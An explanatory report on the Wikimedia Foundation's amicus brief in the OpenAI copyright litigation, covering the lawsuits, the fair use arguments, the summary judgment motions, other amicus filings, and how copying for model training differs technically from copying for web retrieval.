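# The Wikimedia Foundation's brief on AI training and web retrieval in the OpenAI copyright case

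## What is the OpenAI copyright case, and what must Judge Stein decide?

*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* is a group of lawsuits in the federal trial court in Manhattan (the Southern District of New York). Authors and news publishers accuse OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its investor and partner, of copying books and articles without permission to build and run their chatbots. The companies' main defense is fair use, an American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts apply it case by case, weighing four factors. Every side has filed motions asking Judge Sidney H. Stein to decide much of the dispute without a trial. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, is one of several dozen outsiders to the case who have sent him their views.

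### How the suits reached one judge

The Authors Guild, a writers' advocacy organisation, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Others filed similar suits, and by early 2025 there were twelve, four in northern California and eight in New York.

Federal law lets a panel of judges send related suits to a single court, so that the parties gather evidence once and one judge makes the preliminary rulings. OpenAI asked for this and wanted the suits sent to a court in California. Almost all the plaintiffs who responded opposed any merger. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025), dated 3 April, combined the suits in New York, where Stein already presided over six of them. The plaintiffs had stressed how much their claims differed. Novelists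 complained about the use of books to train the models, newspapers about both training and the models' output, and a group of YouTube creators about the use of transcripts of their videos. The panel replied that all of them would need the same evidence on how OpenAI trained its models, and that a judge can run different claims on separate tracks. Stein has done roughly that, so the case now has one set of briefs for books and another for news.

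The transfer covers all proceedings before trial. In *Case Management Order No. 1* (2025), dated 30 April, Stein paused the existing deadlines and barred the parties from filing motions for judgment without his permission, so the major legal questions were put off for more than a year while the two sides fought over evidence.

Judge Stein has ruled on some motions to dismiss, which test only whether a complaint's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong. In April 2025 he let several of the news publishers' claims go forward and threw out others, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). On 27 October 2025 he refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's answers themselves infringe, according to Smith's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*. Neither ruling decided whether anything was fair use.

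### Who is suing, and over what

The news plaintiffs are The New York Times; the Daily News and seven sister papers, such as the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post; The Intercept; the Center for Investigative Reporting, which runs Mother Jones; and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and other sites. Ziff Davis sued in April 2025 and joined the others later. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site that reviewed the September filings in detail, the plaintiffs together assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, including over six million Times articles published between 1928 and 2024.

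The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the defendants built their models by copying millions of its articles, and that the resulting products can recite those articles, summarise them closely and imitate their style. It separately alleges that the chatbots use the index behind Microsoft's Bing search engine to produce excerpts and summaries much longer than an ordinary search result. The Times says these give readers less reason to visit its site or subscribe, and that it loses advertising and licensing income as well. The news plaintiffs also sue under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing author names, titles and similar notices from a work to enable or hide infringement.

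The class plaintiffs are book authors suing on behalf of a proposed class, which means they hope to represent many other writers whose books the companies copied. They include John Grisham, George R. R. Martin, Jodi Picoult and David Baldacci, and the Authors Guild is suing alongside them. They press claims over 194 books in the Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). They say that OpenAI took the books from pirate sites and used them to build a machine that can produce competing books in minutes, and that Microsoft is also liable because it profited from this and could have stopped it.

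### Acquiring, training, answering

It helps to divide the defendants' conduct into three acts, because a court can excuse one and condemn another.

The class plaintiffs say that OpenAI employees downloaded books in 2018 and 2019 from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a well-known pirate library. OpenAI acknowledges that it used LibGen books to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and says that none of the later models in the case used them. It deleted the files in 2022, and the plaintiffs say it did so out of legal worry. OpenAI got the news articles largely by scraping, the automated copying of pages from websites. It scraped some pages for its own datasets and got others through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that keeps a public archive of billions of pages. PPC Land reports that OpenAI also obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles under a licence that allowed only non-commercial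 work on language.

The second act is training, which adjusts a model's numerical weights so that it predicts text better. Nobody disputes that this involves making copies, both when a company assembles the data and when it runs the data through the model, but the parties disagree about what the copies were for. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the book cases, OpenAI says it wanted the statistical patterns of language, which nobody owns. The authors reply that the model also takes in their word choice, syntax and turns of phrase, and they cite an internal OpenAI presentation according to which the training objective made its "models want to regurgitate" the text. Seven models are at issue, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o mini (2024). The ruling will therefore concern what OpenAI did several model generations ago, though its reasoning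 would also matter for newer models.

The third act is producing outputs, a term that covers two mechanisms. A model may repeat a passage that it memorised in training. Or the chatbot may find pages when a user asks a question and put passages from them in the model's prompt, so that the answer draws on them. This second mechanism is web retrieval, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. OpenAI's lawyers call the company's version Browse. The news plaintiffs use the term grounding, which means basing an answer on source text supplied to the model when it answers. Web retrieval involves new copying, whether or not anyone has trained a model on the page before.

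Experts for both sides found that ChatGPT rarely repeats memorised text from the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the news cases, which has the same title as its brief on books, reports that the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim repetitions of the publishers' articles. For the books, he found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages, all but two of them 32 words or shorter. The plaintiffs' experts searched overlapping samples and found similarly low rates. They then tried to make the models reproduce the works. After more than 5.3 million prompts, the authors' expert got one run of 1,899 words from Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6 per cent of the novel. The news plaintiffs' experts used over 250 million prompts and got partial text from fewer than 2.6 per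 cent of the articles in the suit.

Those figures favor OpenAI, but most of the 20 million conversations presumably had nothing to do with news or novels, so the rate is a poor guide to what happens when somebody asks for an article. A count of verbatim passages also doesn't address the complaint about detailed summaries. The claim Stein allowed to proceed in October 2025 rested partly on a ChatGPT summary of *A Game of Thrones*, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?* explains. But earlier that year, in the news cases, he had written that two works are not legally similar if they share only facts and ideas, and OpenAI now relies heavily on that point. The same sort of summary may therefore be lawful for a news report and unlawful for a novel, because a novel's plot is the author's invention rather than a fact.

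### The four factors

Fair use is a defence that allows some copying of protected work without permission. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to consider: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the original's market or value.

Suppose a local paper prints a long review of a new restaurant, and a neighbour who runs a street newsletter quotes two sentences of it to argue that the critic was unfair to the cook. Her use is almost certainly fair, because her purpose is criticism, which was not the paper's, she took very little, and nobody will stop buying the paper because of her. It counts a little against her that the review is opinion written in a style of its own, which the law protects more strongly than a list of opening hours. If she instead reprints the whole review because her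 readers want to know where to eat, she would very likely lose, since she is using the paper's text for the same purpose and its customers can get it from her for free.

Most of the dispute in the OpenAI case is about the first and fourth fair use factors. Under the first, judges ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from that of the original work. A greater difference favors the copier more strongly. Making money from the copy counts against the copier but is not decisive. OpenAI argues that people write books and articles for human readers, and that deriving patterns of language from them is an entirely different purpose. The plaintiffs focus on the finished product, which they say writes books and delivers news.

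The fourth factor is market harm, meaning damage to the sale or licensing of the original work. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, has called it the most important of the four and tells judges to consider also what would happen if everybody behaved as the defendant did. The parties disagree about which kinds of harm count. Harm is clearest when a reader gets a free copy instead of a paid one. The authors also claim harm from losing licence fees that AI companies would otherwise pay, and from large numbers of machine-written books that may reduce sales of their own, even where no sentence matches. Lawyers call this last theory dilution. OpenAI argues that copyright law recognises neither of these as a harm, so much of the dispute depends on a question of law that sales data cannot resolve.

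The second factor, the nature of the copied work, helps OpenAI more against the news publishers than against the novelists, because news is more factual than fiction. On the third factor, the amount copied, the plaintiffs stress that the defendants copied whole works. OpenAI responds that a court should look at how much of the work reaches the public, an argument it draws from a 2015 Second Circuit decision on Google's scanning of library books.

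The judge weighs the factors together without a formula, so one that strongly favors one side can outweigh three that slightly favor the other.

Because fair use is a defence, the defendants carry the burden of proof. OpenAI accepts this but says that the copyright owner must first identify a market that the law protects and that the copying has harmed. In their October brief, the news plaintiffs reject that condition and insist that the burden on market harm lies with the defendants, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), from a site that tracks AI copyright filings. The dispute matters because evidence about what ChatGPT has done to book sales or news traffic is patchy, and in such cases the side with the burden tends to lose.

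### What the September motions ask for

Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, given when no material fact is in real dispute. A fact is material if it could change the outcome, and the dispute is real if a reasonable jury could find for the side opposing the motion. Both sides can ask for summary judgment, as they did here, and the judge considers each request separately. He may grant one, grant either or both in part, or deny both and send the case to a jury. Fair use suits this procedure better than most questions do because the Supreme Court treats the final weighing as a question of law for the judge, though it may depend on facts that a jury has to find.

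OpenAI filed separate motions for books and for news on 4 September 2026. In the book cases, it wants a ruling that training on the authors' works was fair use, and it treats the LibGen downloads as one step in that use. The class plaintiffs say that Stein must judge the downloading by itself, and that a respectable later purpose cannot excuse the initial piracy. They want judgment in their favour on the downloading, the training, and a further distribution of copies. The public version of their motion redacts most details of that distribution, which the Authors Guild calls trading in its announcement. The plaintiffs also want a ruling that Microsoft is liable for OpenAI's infringement. They do not ask for judgment on ChatGPT's outputs in this motion.

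In the news cases, OpenAI asks the court to rule that training on the articles was fair use and that the claim about stripped copyright notices fails. It also asks the court to rule that Browse was fair use or, if not, that the publishers impliedly licensed it by not blocking OpenAI's crawler. Microsoft seeks judgment on all the claims the Times and the Daily News papers bring against it. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft argues training on books and news is fair use. Microsoft also filed a separate *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) in the book cases.

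The news plaintiffs' own motion is a 92-page brief. According to PPC Land, they ask Stein to hold the defendants liable for copying at five stages: acquisition, training, grounding, outputs, and a fifth that is completely hidden in the public version. The Times and the Daily News papers limit their request to works where at least 80 per cent of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts also share a run of sixteen words. Weaker matches would go to a jury. The plaintiffs want damages counted by article rather than by newspaper issue, and with millions of articles involved, that choice alone could greatly increase the damages.

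The news plaintiffs are pressing their motion on grounding and outputs only against Microsoft. In July they accused OpenAI of misleading the court about whether it could search its training data and chat logs for their articles, as The New York Times (2026) reported of its own lawsuit, and they asked for financial penalties and other sanctions. They now say their claims against OpenAI on these two points must wait until Stein has dealt with that accusation. Web retrieval is still before him because OpenAI has asked for a ruling on Browse. The book motions are about downloading and training, so anything Stein says this time about fetching pages to build an answer will almost certainly come in the news cases.

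It is hard to judge from outside how much Stein can decide without a jury. Both sides say the facts are undisputed, but they cite different facts. OpenAI's economist studied individual users and found that starting to use ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. The publishers cite Microsoft figures that they say show readers clicking through to their sites less often from Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, than from ordinary Bing search, but the numbers are redacted in the public version. Stein could find that these accounts conflict on a material fact. He could also decide, as OpenAI urges, that lost traffic does not matter where readers came only for the facts, in which case he would not need to choose between the experts.

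Stein also has few earlier rulings to follow. Two federal judges in California ruled in 2025 that training on books was transformative, and OpenAI relies on both rulings. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times argues that those cases differ from its own and that only Supreme Court and Second Circuit precedents bind a New York judge. The Times is right on the second point, so Stein may find the California opinions persuasive but is free to disagree with them.

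### Where the case stands

The motions were filed on 4 September, a day after the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI on training. The responses followed on 23 October. The news plaintiffs responded to OpenAI and Microsoft together in 76 pages, and OpenAI responded to the publishers in 37, repeating its count of 24 verbatim passages, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Large parts of this record remain under seal.

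In the same month, Stein struck out a piece of the plaintiffs' evidence, a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones, after OpenAI's lawyers said that the researcher had failed to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. The researcher denies the conflict, but *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs did not contest the request. Losing the study hurts their dilution argument, which needs this kind of evidence.

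Amicus briefs, written arguments from people outside the case, were due by 30 October, and the Wikimedia Foundation asked to file one on 29 October. Stein approved 56 of them on 6 November, when the parties' final briefs were due. Oral argument comes next. When Hendrix last updated his account, on 12 November, Stein had not taken up the motions and no hearing date had been announced. Axios reported in September that Stein was likely to decide within months whether the case, or the main parts of it, should go to trial in 2027.

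## What did the Wikimedia Foundation file, and what does it ask for?

On 29 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation asked Judge Stein for permission to file an amicus brief "in support of neither party" in the OpenAI case. Its lawyers argue that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers probably was not. This account of the brief relies on published reports and the Foundation's public statements.

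Wikipedia's articles are not among the works in the suit, but the Foundation has a stake in the case because AI companies rely heavily on the encyclopedia for training data. Wikipedia has more than 67 million articles in about 300 languages, and some 250,000 volunteers work on it each month, according to C-Level's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026), from the business site of the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo. The Foundation worries that people who get their answers from a chatbot will stop visiting, and it complains that services such as ChatGPT don't always meet the licence's conditions when they reproduce openly licensed text. Wikipedia's volunteers also use language models themselves, to spot vandalism and copyright violations and to find articles that need work. Earlier in 2026, however, Wikipedia banned AI-generated content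 from its pages, according to The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*.

### The filing

The request was a three-page letter to Stein from Rhett O. Millsaps II, of the New York law firm Lex Lumina, with the proposed brief attached. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026), written for PPC Land, gives the fullest account of both. Millsaps signed the brief with three of the Foundation's own lawyers: Jacob Rogers, Aly Marino and Stephen LaPorte, the general counsel.

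The court set the rules for such briefs in an order of 7 August and amended it on 24 September. The limit was 6,000 words, and the Foundation used 5,831. The order also required outsiders to seek permission by motion, which Millsaps gives as the reason the Foundation did not first ask the parties for their consent. He adds the routine assurances that no party or party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and that nobody except Wikimedia paid for it. Funding was already contentious in this case, since Stein struck out one of the plaintiffs' studies that same month after a dispute over its author's disclosures.

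The Foundation announced the filing on 30 October, with statements from LaPorte and from its chief executive, Bernadette Meehan. (C-Level gives that as the filing date too.) LaPorte warned that a ruling that applied fair use carelessly "could threaten the sustainability of free knowledge", and the Foundation believes a sweeping win for either side would pose that danger.

### The three positions

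The Foundation takes a separate position on each of three acts:

1. **Scraping.** Copying a page from a website should not, by itself, count as a copyright "use". This helps OpenAI and Microsoft. The news plaintiffs want Stein to hold the defendants liable for acquiring the articles, whatever they did with them afterwards, and he could hardly do that for scraped pages if he accepted the Foundation's view.
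2. **Training.** Training the models was probably fair use. This also helps OpenAI and Microsoft, and it does so in the book cases as well as the news cases.
3. **Web retrieval.** Building an answer from fetched pages is probably not fair use, so the chatbot's operator must follow each source's licence. This helps the news plaintiffs. For Wikipedia's text, the licence is CC BY-SA 4.0, which requires credit and the same licence on shared adaptations.

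The Foundation's positions partly favour OpenAI. If Stein adopted all three, OpenAI would win on training, its main request, and the news plaintiffs would lose on both training and the scraping of their sites. But OpenAI would not get its ruling that Browse was fair use, and Stein would then have to consider OpenAI's fallback argument about an implied licence.

Microsoft would be exposed too. The Foundation's argument is about ChatGPT, but the same reasoning would presumably apply to Copilot. The news plaintiffs are pressing their own motion on grounding only against Microsoft.

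The book authors would gain very little from the brief. Their motion is about downloading and training, while the brief's one position that favors copyright owners is about retrieval, which is irrelevant to a novel that OpenAI took from LibGen in 2018. The brief's scraping argument might not hurt them much either, because it is about copying pages from websites, and a judge could easily treat a pirate library differently.

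Unlike the Foundation, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, takes a side. It titled its brief as one supporting the plaintiffs' opposition to the defendants' motions. Its lawyers argue that training is not transformative, that a real market for training licences exists, and that the knowing use of pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. They concede nothing to OpenAI on training, whereas the Foundation would have OpenAI win on that issue.

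The Foundation qualifies both of its positions on fair use with "likely". This caution is sensible for an outsider, because fair use depends on the facts and much of the evidence is under seal.

### Why the Foundation says Stein should listen

Millsaps gives the court three reasons to accept the brief. The Foundation can explain how a ruling would affect the open-knowledge movement, the people and projects that share their work under Creative Commons licences. It has also spent years building its own machine-learning tools, which he says gives it "a different and more balanced approach to fair use" than either party's. Third, he writes that the effect of retrieval on the flow of information between human authors and their audiences is "not explored deeply by either party". He cites a 2015 decision, *United States v. Yaroshenko*, in which the court described a valid amicus as one that offers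 a fresh perspective on an unsettled legal question that the parties have not fully addressed.

The first reason is convincing. OpenAI and the newspapers are arguing about works whose owners want payment, and neither has much reason to think about text that anyone may reuse for free if they credit it and share any adaptations under the same terms. The second reason rests partly on how the Foundation describes itself, but an organisation that supplies training data and uses the resulting tools does have experience on both sides of the dispute.

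Rijo says the third reason is questionable, and it is wrong if it means that the parties have neglected retrieval in general. OpenAI's September motion has a separate section on Browse, according to PPC Land, and the news plaintiffs' motion covers grounding. PayAuthors reported that in October the publishers argued again that retrieval is not fair use and that OpenAI had no implied licence for it.

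Millsaps's wording is narrower than that. He is talking about what retrieval does to the relationship between authors and readers. The publishers also discuss some of this. They point to the fall in click-throughs from Copilot, and PPC Land reports that they cite 1,500 crawls per referral (a reader who follows a link from elsewhere to a site). But they offer these figures as evidence of lost business. Wikipedia has no subscriptions or advertising to lose, but if its readers stay away, it loses people who might have corrected an article or written a new one. Nobody suing OpenAI has a reason to dwell on that. On this narrower reading Millsaps has a point, although he presumably could not see the sealed passages, where the parties may have said more.

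Retrieval also seems to have received less attention than training in the other amicus briefs. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that filed for the defendants, sorted the briefs under transformativeness, market harm, good faith, piracy and the licensing market, according to Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Retrieval does not have its own heading. At least 44 of the briefs discuss the authors' dilution theory. The Foundation's choice of subject is therefore more useful to a judge who has many briefs about training, though this doesn't prove that the parties overlooked anything.

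### What an amicus brief can and cannot do

The Foundation formally asked the court only for permission to file its brief. Unlike a plaintiff, an amicus cannot ask for damages or an order to stop the copying, question witnesses, or appeal. The brief is argument rather than evidence, so it does not establish the Foundation's warnings about the web as facts in the case.

Stein did not have to accept the brief. Millsaps acknowledges in his letter that a district court has "broad discretion" over whether to do so. The Justice Department was in a stronger position when it backed OpenAI in September, because the government can file a statement of interest without asking permission, as the law professor Matthew Sag explains on his website. Even the government's filing has "advisory rather than legal weight", according to Reuters' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case* (2026).

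American judges also generally let the parties define the dispute, so a judge can easily pass over an argument that only an outsider has made. This could matter for the Foundation's position on scraping, because in the book cases OpenAI has defended its downloads as one step in a fair use, which differs from arguing that no use took place.

An amicus can describe consequences that the parties have no reason to mention and propose an outcome that neither of them wants. OpenAI will not suggest that Stein approve its training but rule against Browse, and the publishers will not offer to drop their claims over training in return for a win on retrieval. If Stein is drawn to such a ruling, he now has a legal argument for it from an organisation that is not seeking damages.

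Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs on 6 November, and Hendrix lists the Foundation's among those in the case. Before then, PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026), dated 31 October, and Rijo, writing on 2 November, both noted that the court had not yet ruled on permission. The approval allows Stein to consider the brief but doesn't indicate whether he agrees with it.

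### The other briefs

Albanese, who edits the trade site Publishing Perspectives and read all the briefs, counted 52 at the 30 October deadline, with 26 supporting the plaintiffs, 18 the defendants and 8 neither. Kang later counted 56, with 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. Neither writer explains the difference, but the early count most likely missed a few filings that were slow to appear on the public docket. Kang, whose organisation Authors Alliance filed for the defendants, thinks 56 is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court.

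Both sides have emphasized how many briefs support them. The Copyright Alliance also counted 52 briefs, and Harfield (2026), in *Majority of ... Amicus Briefs Support Plaintiff Copyright Owners*, reported on its website that most of them supported the plaintiffs. By Albanese's figures, exactly half did. In the final count, 29 briefs support the plaintiffs and 27 are neutral or support the defendants, so the plaintiffs do have a majority. The count should matter little to Stein, who is deciding a legal question.

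Both sides have supporters in the arts and the technology industry. The plaintiffs' supporters include the Association of American Publishers, the record industry's trade body, the actors' and screenwriters' unions, the filmmaker Ken Burns, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and a group of AI startups. The defendants' supporters include the image generator Midjourney, the investment firm Khosla Ventures and several technology trade groups. The writer Kevin Kelly and the musician Trevor Lawrence Jr. also joined briefs for the defendants.

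Many of the groups with aims closest to Wikimedia's also supported OpenAI and Microsoft. They include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, the American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries and Authors Alliance. Public Knowledge, another advocate of open access to information, supported the defendants in part. The Foundation agrees with these groups about training, so retrieval is largely why it filed separately.

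A brief filed in support of neither party can still favor one side. The talent firm Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett, said they advocated no outcome but argued that it is practical to license works for AI training. Hendrix points out that this argument favors the plaintiffs. Hendrix also lists Sag among those supporting neither party, but Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls the defendants' training "profoundly transformative" and finds no harm to licensing markets. He would weigh OpenAI's use of disreputable sources under the fourth fair use factor rather than treat it as a separate use. He concedes a few points to the plaintiffs, including that lawful access to the works may matter in some circumstances, but a judge who followed his reasoning would give OpenAI most of what it wants on training.

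OpenAI evidently reads Sag that way. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 30 October the company published extracts from 20 filings in its support, including Sag's. OpenAI left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which agrees that training was probably fair use but wants Stein to rule against the company on Browse.

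## How does copying for training differ from copying for web retrieval, and where do they blur?

Training and web retrieval can start with a copy of the same web page, so the Wikimedia Foundation's proposal to treat them differently works only if a court can tell them apart.

Suppose Wikipedia's article on the barn owl is 3,000 words long and includes the sentence "A barn owl can catch a mouse in total darkness by hearing alone." The sentence and all the figures about this article are made up.

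### Training: from page to weights

A crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, requests the article from Wikipedia's servers and saves it. OpenAI can run the crawler itself or take the page from Common Crawl's archive. A company can also get Wikipedia without scraping, because the Foundation publishes complete copies of the encyclopedia for anyone to download.

The saved page is mostly code. In its brief on the news cases, OpenAI says its scripts extract the readable text from thousands of lines of HTML, graphics specifications and hidden data fields. This step can remove bylines, and the publishers' claim about stripped copyright notices concerns that removal. On a Wikipedia page, the licence notice and the link to the list of contributors sit outside the main text, so such a script would probably drop both. The remaining text goes into a stored dataset with text from billions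 of other pages.

Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The barn owl article might become 4,000 tokens. The numbers are still a complete copy, since a simple program can turn them back into the original text. If the dataset has 10 trillion tokens, the article makes up one part in 2.5 billion.

Software loads a stretch of the article into the training chips' memory, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. For example, it might give "hearing" a probability of 0.1 after the words "in total darkness by". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, which here is about 2.3. It would be zero if the model had given "hearing" a probability of 1. The software calculates how a small change in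 each weight would affect the error and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Each update is based on a large batch of texts, so it also reflects recipes, court rulings and football reports. Afterwards the probability of "hearing" might be 0.1001. The next batch then replaces this one in the chips' memory.

After training, the article's effect is spread across billions of numbers in the model that other texts have also shaped, so nobody can find a file containing the article or delete the article from the model. If a volunteer later corrects a mistake on the page, the model stays the same until somebody retrains it.

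### Web retrieval: from question to answer

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how barn owls hunt at night. Some of the copying has already happened, because a search engine has to build an index of the web in advance. The simplest index, like the one at the back of a book, lists each word with the pages that contain it, so the engine can find pages with "barn", "owl" and "hunt" without searching the whole web each time.

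Matching words can miss relevant passages. The sentence about catching a mouse by hearing answers the question well but does not contain the word "hunt". Many systems therefore also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise what a passage is about. A model produces similar lists for passages with similar meanings, even when their wording differs.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, named the technique and used Wikipedia as their source. They split the articles in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each and computed an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for every piece. For each question, they computed another embedding and scored each piece by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adding the results.

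Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the question is (0.9, 0.2) and the barn owl passage is (0.8, 0.1), the score is (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74. A passage about the computer mouse, at (0.1, 0.9), scores 0.27. In Lewis and colleagues' notation, the probability of choosing passage *z* for question *x* is proportional to exp(**d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*)), where **d**(*z*) is the passage's embedding and **q**(*x*) is the question's, so the highest-scoring passages rank first. During training, their system took the top five or ten passages, joined each one to the question, and gave the result to a language model to continue.

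The language model can't quote from an embedding, so the system must keep the passage itself alongside the embedding or fetch the page again.

OpenAI describes Browse as working in roughly the same order, but with the live web instead of a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The software first turned the user's question into a search query and added context, such as the city and the date in OpenAI's example, "when does MoMA open today". Microsoft's Bing returned results with a short snippet from each page, which the software used to judge relevance. It then requested some of those pages and selected a limited excerpt from each. OpenAI says that more than 96 per cent of the copies the publishers attribute to Browse were only Bing's snippets, and that in those instances it never requested the page.

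The excerpts then go into the prompt with the question. A prompt of 5,000 tokens might include 1,000 from the barn owl article, 3,000 from other pages, and 1,000 of instructions and conversation. The article would then make up a fifth of the prompt, which is 500 million times its share of the training set. The two shares are not strictly comparable, since the training share affects the weights while the prompt share affects a single answer. But the difference explains how a model can closely follow a page in its prompt even if training on that page left almost no trace.

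With retrieval, the model still generates the answer one token at a time, and its weights do not change. ChatGPT adds links to its sources. If a volunteer corrects the article, ChatGPT's answers can include the correction once the software fetches the new version. Lewis and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 when they updated what their system could answer by replacing its copy of Wikipedia with another one.

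### How long the copies last and who can read them

Training and web retrieval leave different copies behind. The lifetimes below are typical, but companies can keep most of these copies longer.

| Copy | How long it lasts | Can a reader see the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | | |
| Downloaded page | Often years | Not in the company's own files, though Common Crawl's archive is public |
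| Dataset and tokens | Until the company deletes them | No |
| Text in the chips' memory | A moment | No |
| Trained weights | As long as anyone keeps the model | Only if the model repeats memorised text |
| **Web retrieval** | | |
| Page in a search index | Until the search engine updates or drops it | A snippet, in search results |
| Fetched page | Seconds, or longer in a cache | Not in the chatbot |
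| Excerpt in the prompt | One answer or conversation, and longer in logs | OpenAI says it does not display these |
| Answer | Until the user or company deletes it | Yes, including any wording taken from the source |

A company may keep a dataset for years, as OpenAI did with its LibGen books. Answers can also last longer than users expect, because a court order required OpenAI, for part of this lawsuit, to preserve chat output it would otherwise have deleted. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended that general duty in October 2025, with some exceptions.

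Copies made for training generally last longer than those made for retrieval, most of which are brief. Readers do not see the training copies, whereas retrieval ends by giving a reader some text. These differences are a large part of why the Foundation would treat the two differently. Whether a short-lived or hidden copy counts as a legal "use" at all is a separate question.

### OpenAI's different crawlers

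A website can tell OpenAI's programs apart because each one identifies itself by name when it requests a page. In its current documentation for website owners, OpenAI describes three that matter here:

- **GPTBot** collects pages that OpenAI may use to train its models.
- **OAI-SearchBot** collects pages so that they can appear in ChatGPT's search results.
- **ChatGPT-User** opens a page when a user's request calls for it. It does not crawl the web automatically.

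Other companies divide the work in a similar way. Cloudflare, which helps websites manage traffic, sorts bots into AI crawlers, AI search and AI assistants in its *Bot reference*. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has one bot in each category.

Site owners can use robots.txt, a public file, to ask crawlers not to visit certain pages. OpenAI has separate settings for GPTBot, its training crawler, and OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler, so a newspaper can refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's search answers. Many sites have made a similar distinction. In August 2024, 35.7 per cent of the world's 1,000 most popular sites refused GPTBot but only 12.7 per cent refused ChatGPT-User, according to Originality.AI figures reported by PPC Land.

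GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot have separate names, but according to OpenAI's documentation, the company may crawl a site once for both training and search if the site allows both bots. The same saved file of the barn owl article could then serve both purposes, and the crawler's name would not show how OpenAI used it.

OpenAI also loosened its terms for fetching pages at a user's request. Until 9 December 2025, it listed ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches these pages, among those that robots.txt governed, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI now says the file's rules "may not apply" because a user started the request. A site owner can still refuse the connection at the server, but that takes more work than editing a text file.

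### The grounding test

The Foundation's rule apparently extends beyond RAG. Technobezz, a technology news site, reported in October 2026 that it also covers newer methods that serve the same grounding function. That fits C-Level's summary, in which the Foundation contrasts training with "techniques such as" RAG, but the wording of a newspaper summary is weak confirmation.

TecStudio's *Wikimedia entra em ação de IA e copyright com proposta de meio-termo* (2026), a Brazilian report based on The Verge's coverage of the brief, says that under the rule an operator needs a licence if its model brings up copies of a work in response to questions and gives them to users in a way that replaces their engagement with the original.

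These reports suggest two questions a judge could ask: whether the system supplied source text to the model when it answered, and whether the user received something that substitutes for the source. For ordinary web retrieval, the answer to both is often yes. The cases below are harder, and sometimes the two answers differ.

Defining the rule by function makes sense because engineers keep inventing variations on retrieval. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026) cites agentic, corrective and adaptive versions, among others. Broadly, an agentic system plans its own series of searches, a corrective one checks the passages it found and tries again if they are poor, and an adaptive one searches more for harder questions. All of them give the model source text before it answers, so a rule about grounding would cover them without new wording. The rule would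 also apply beyond chatbots. The A.V. Club took the Foundation's position to include Google's AI overview, the generated summary that appears with search results.

### Text that a model has memorised

A model sometimes repeats part of a page that isn't in its input. This happens when training has made each successive token almost certain, usually because the passage occurred many times in the dataset. Repeating a long passage requires a very high probability at every step. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, its chance of producing 40 in a row is about 1.5 per cent. At 0.99 per token, the chance is about 67 per cent.

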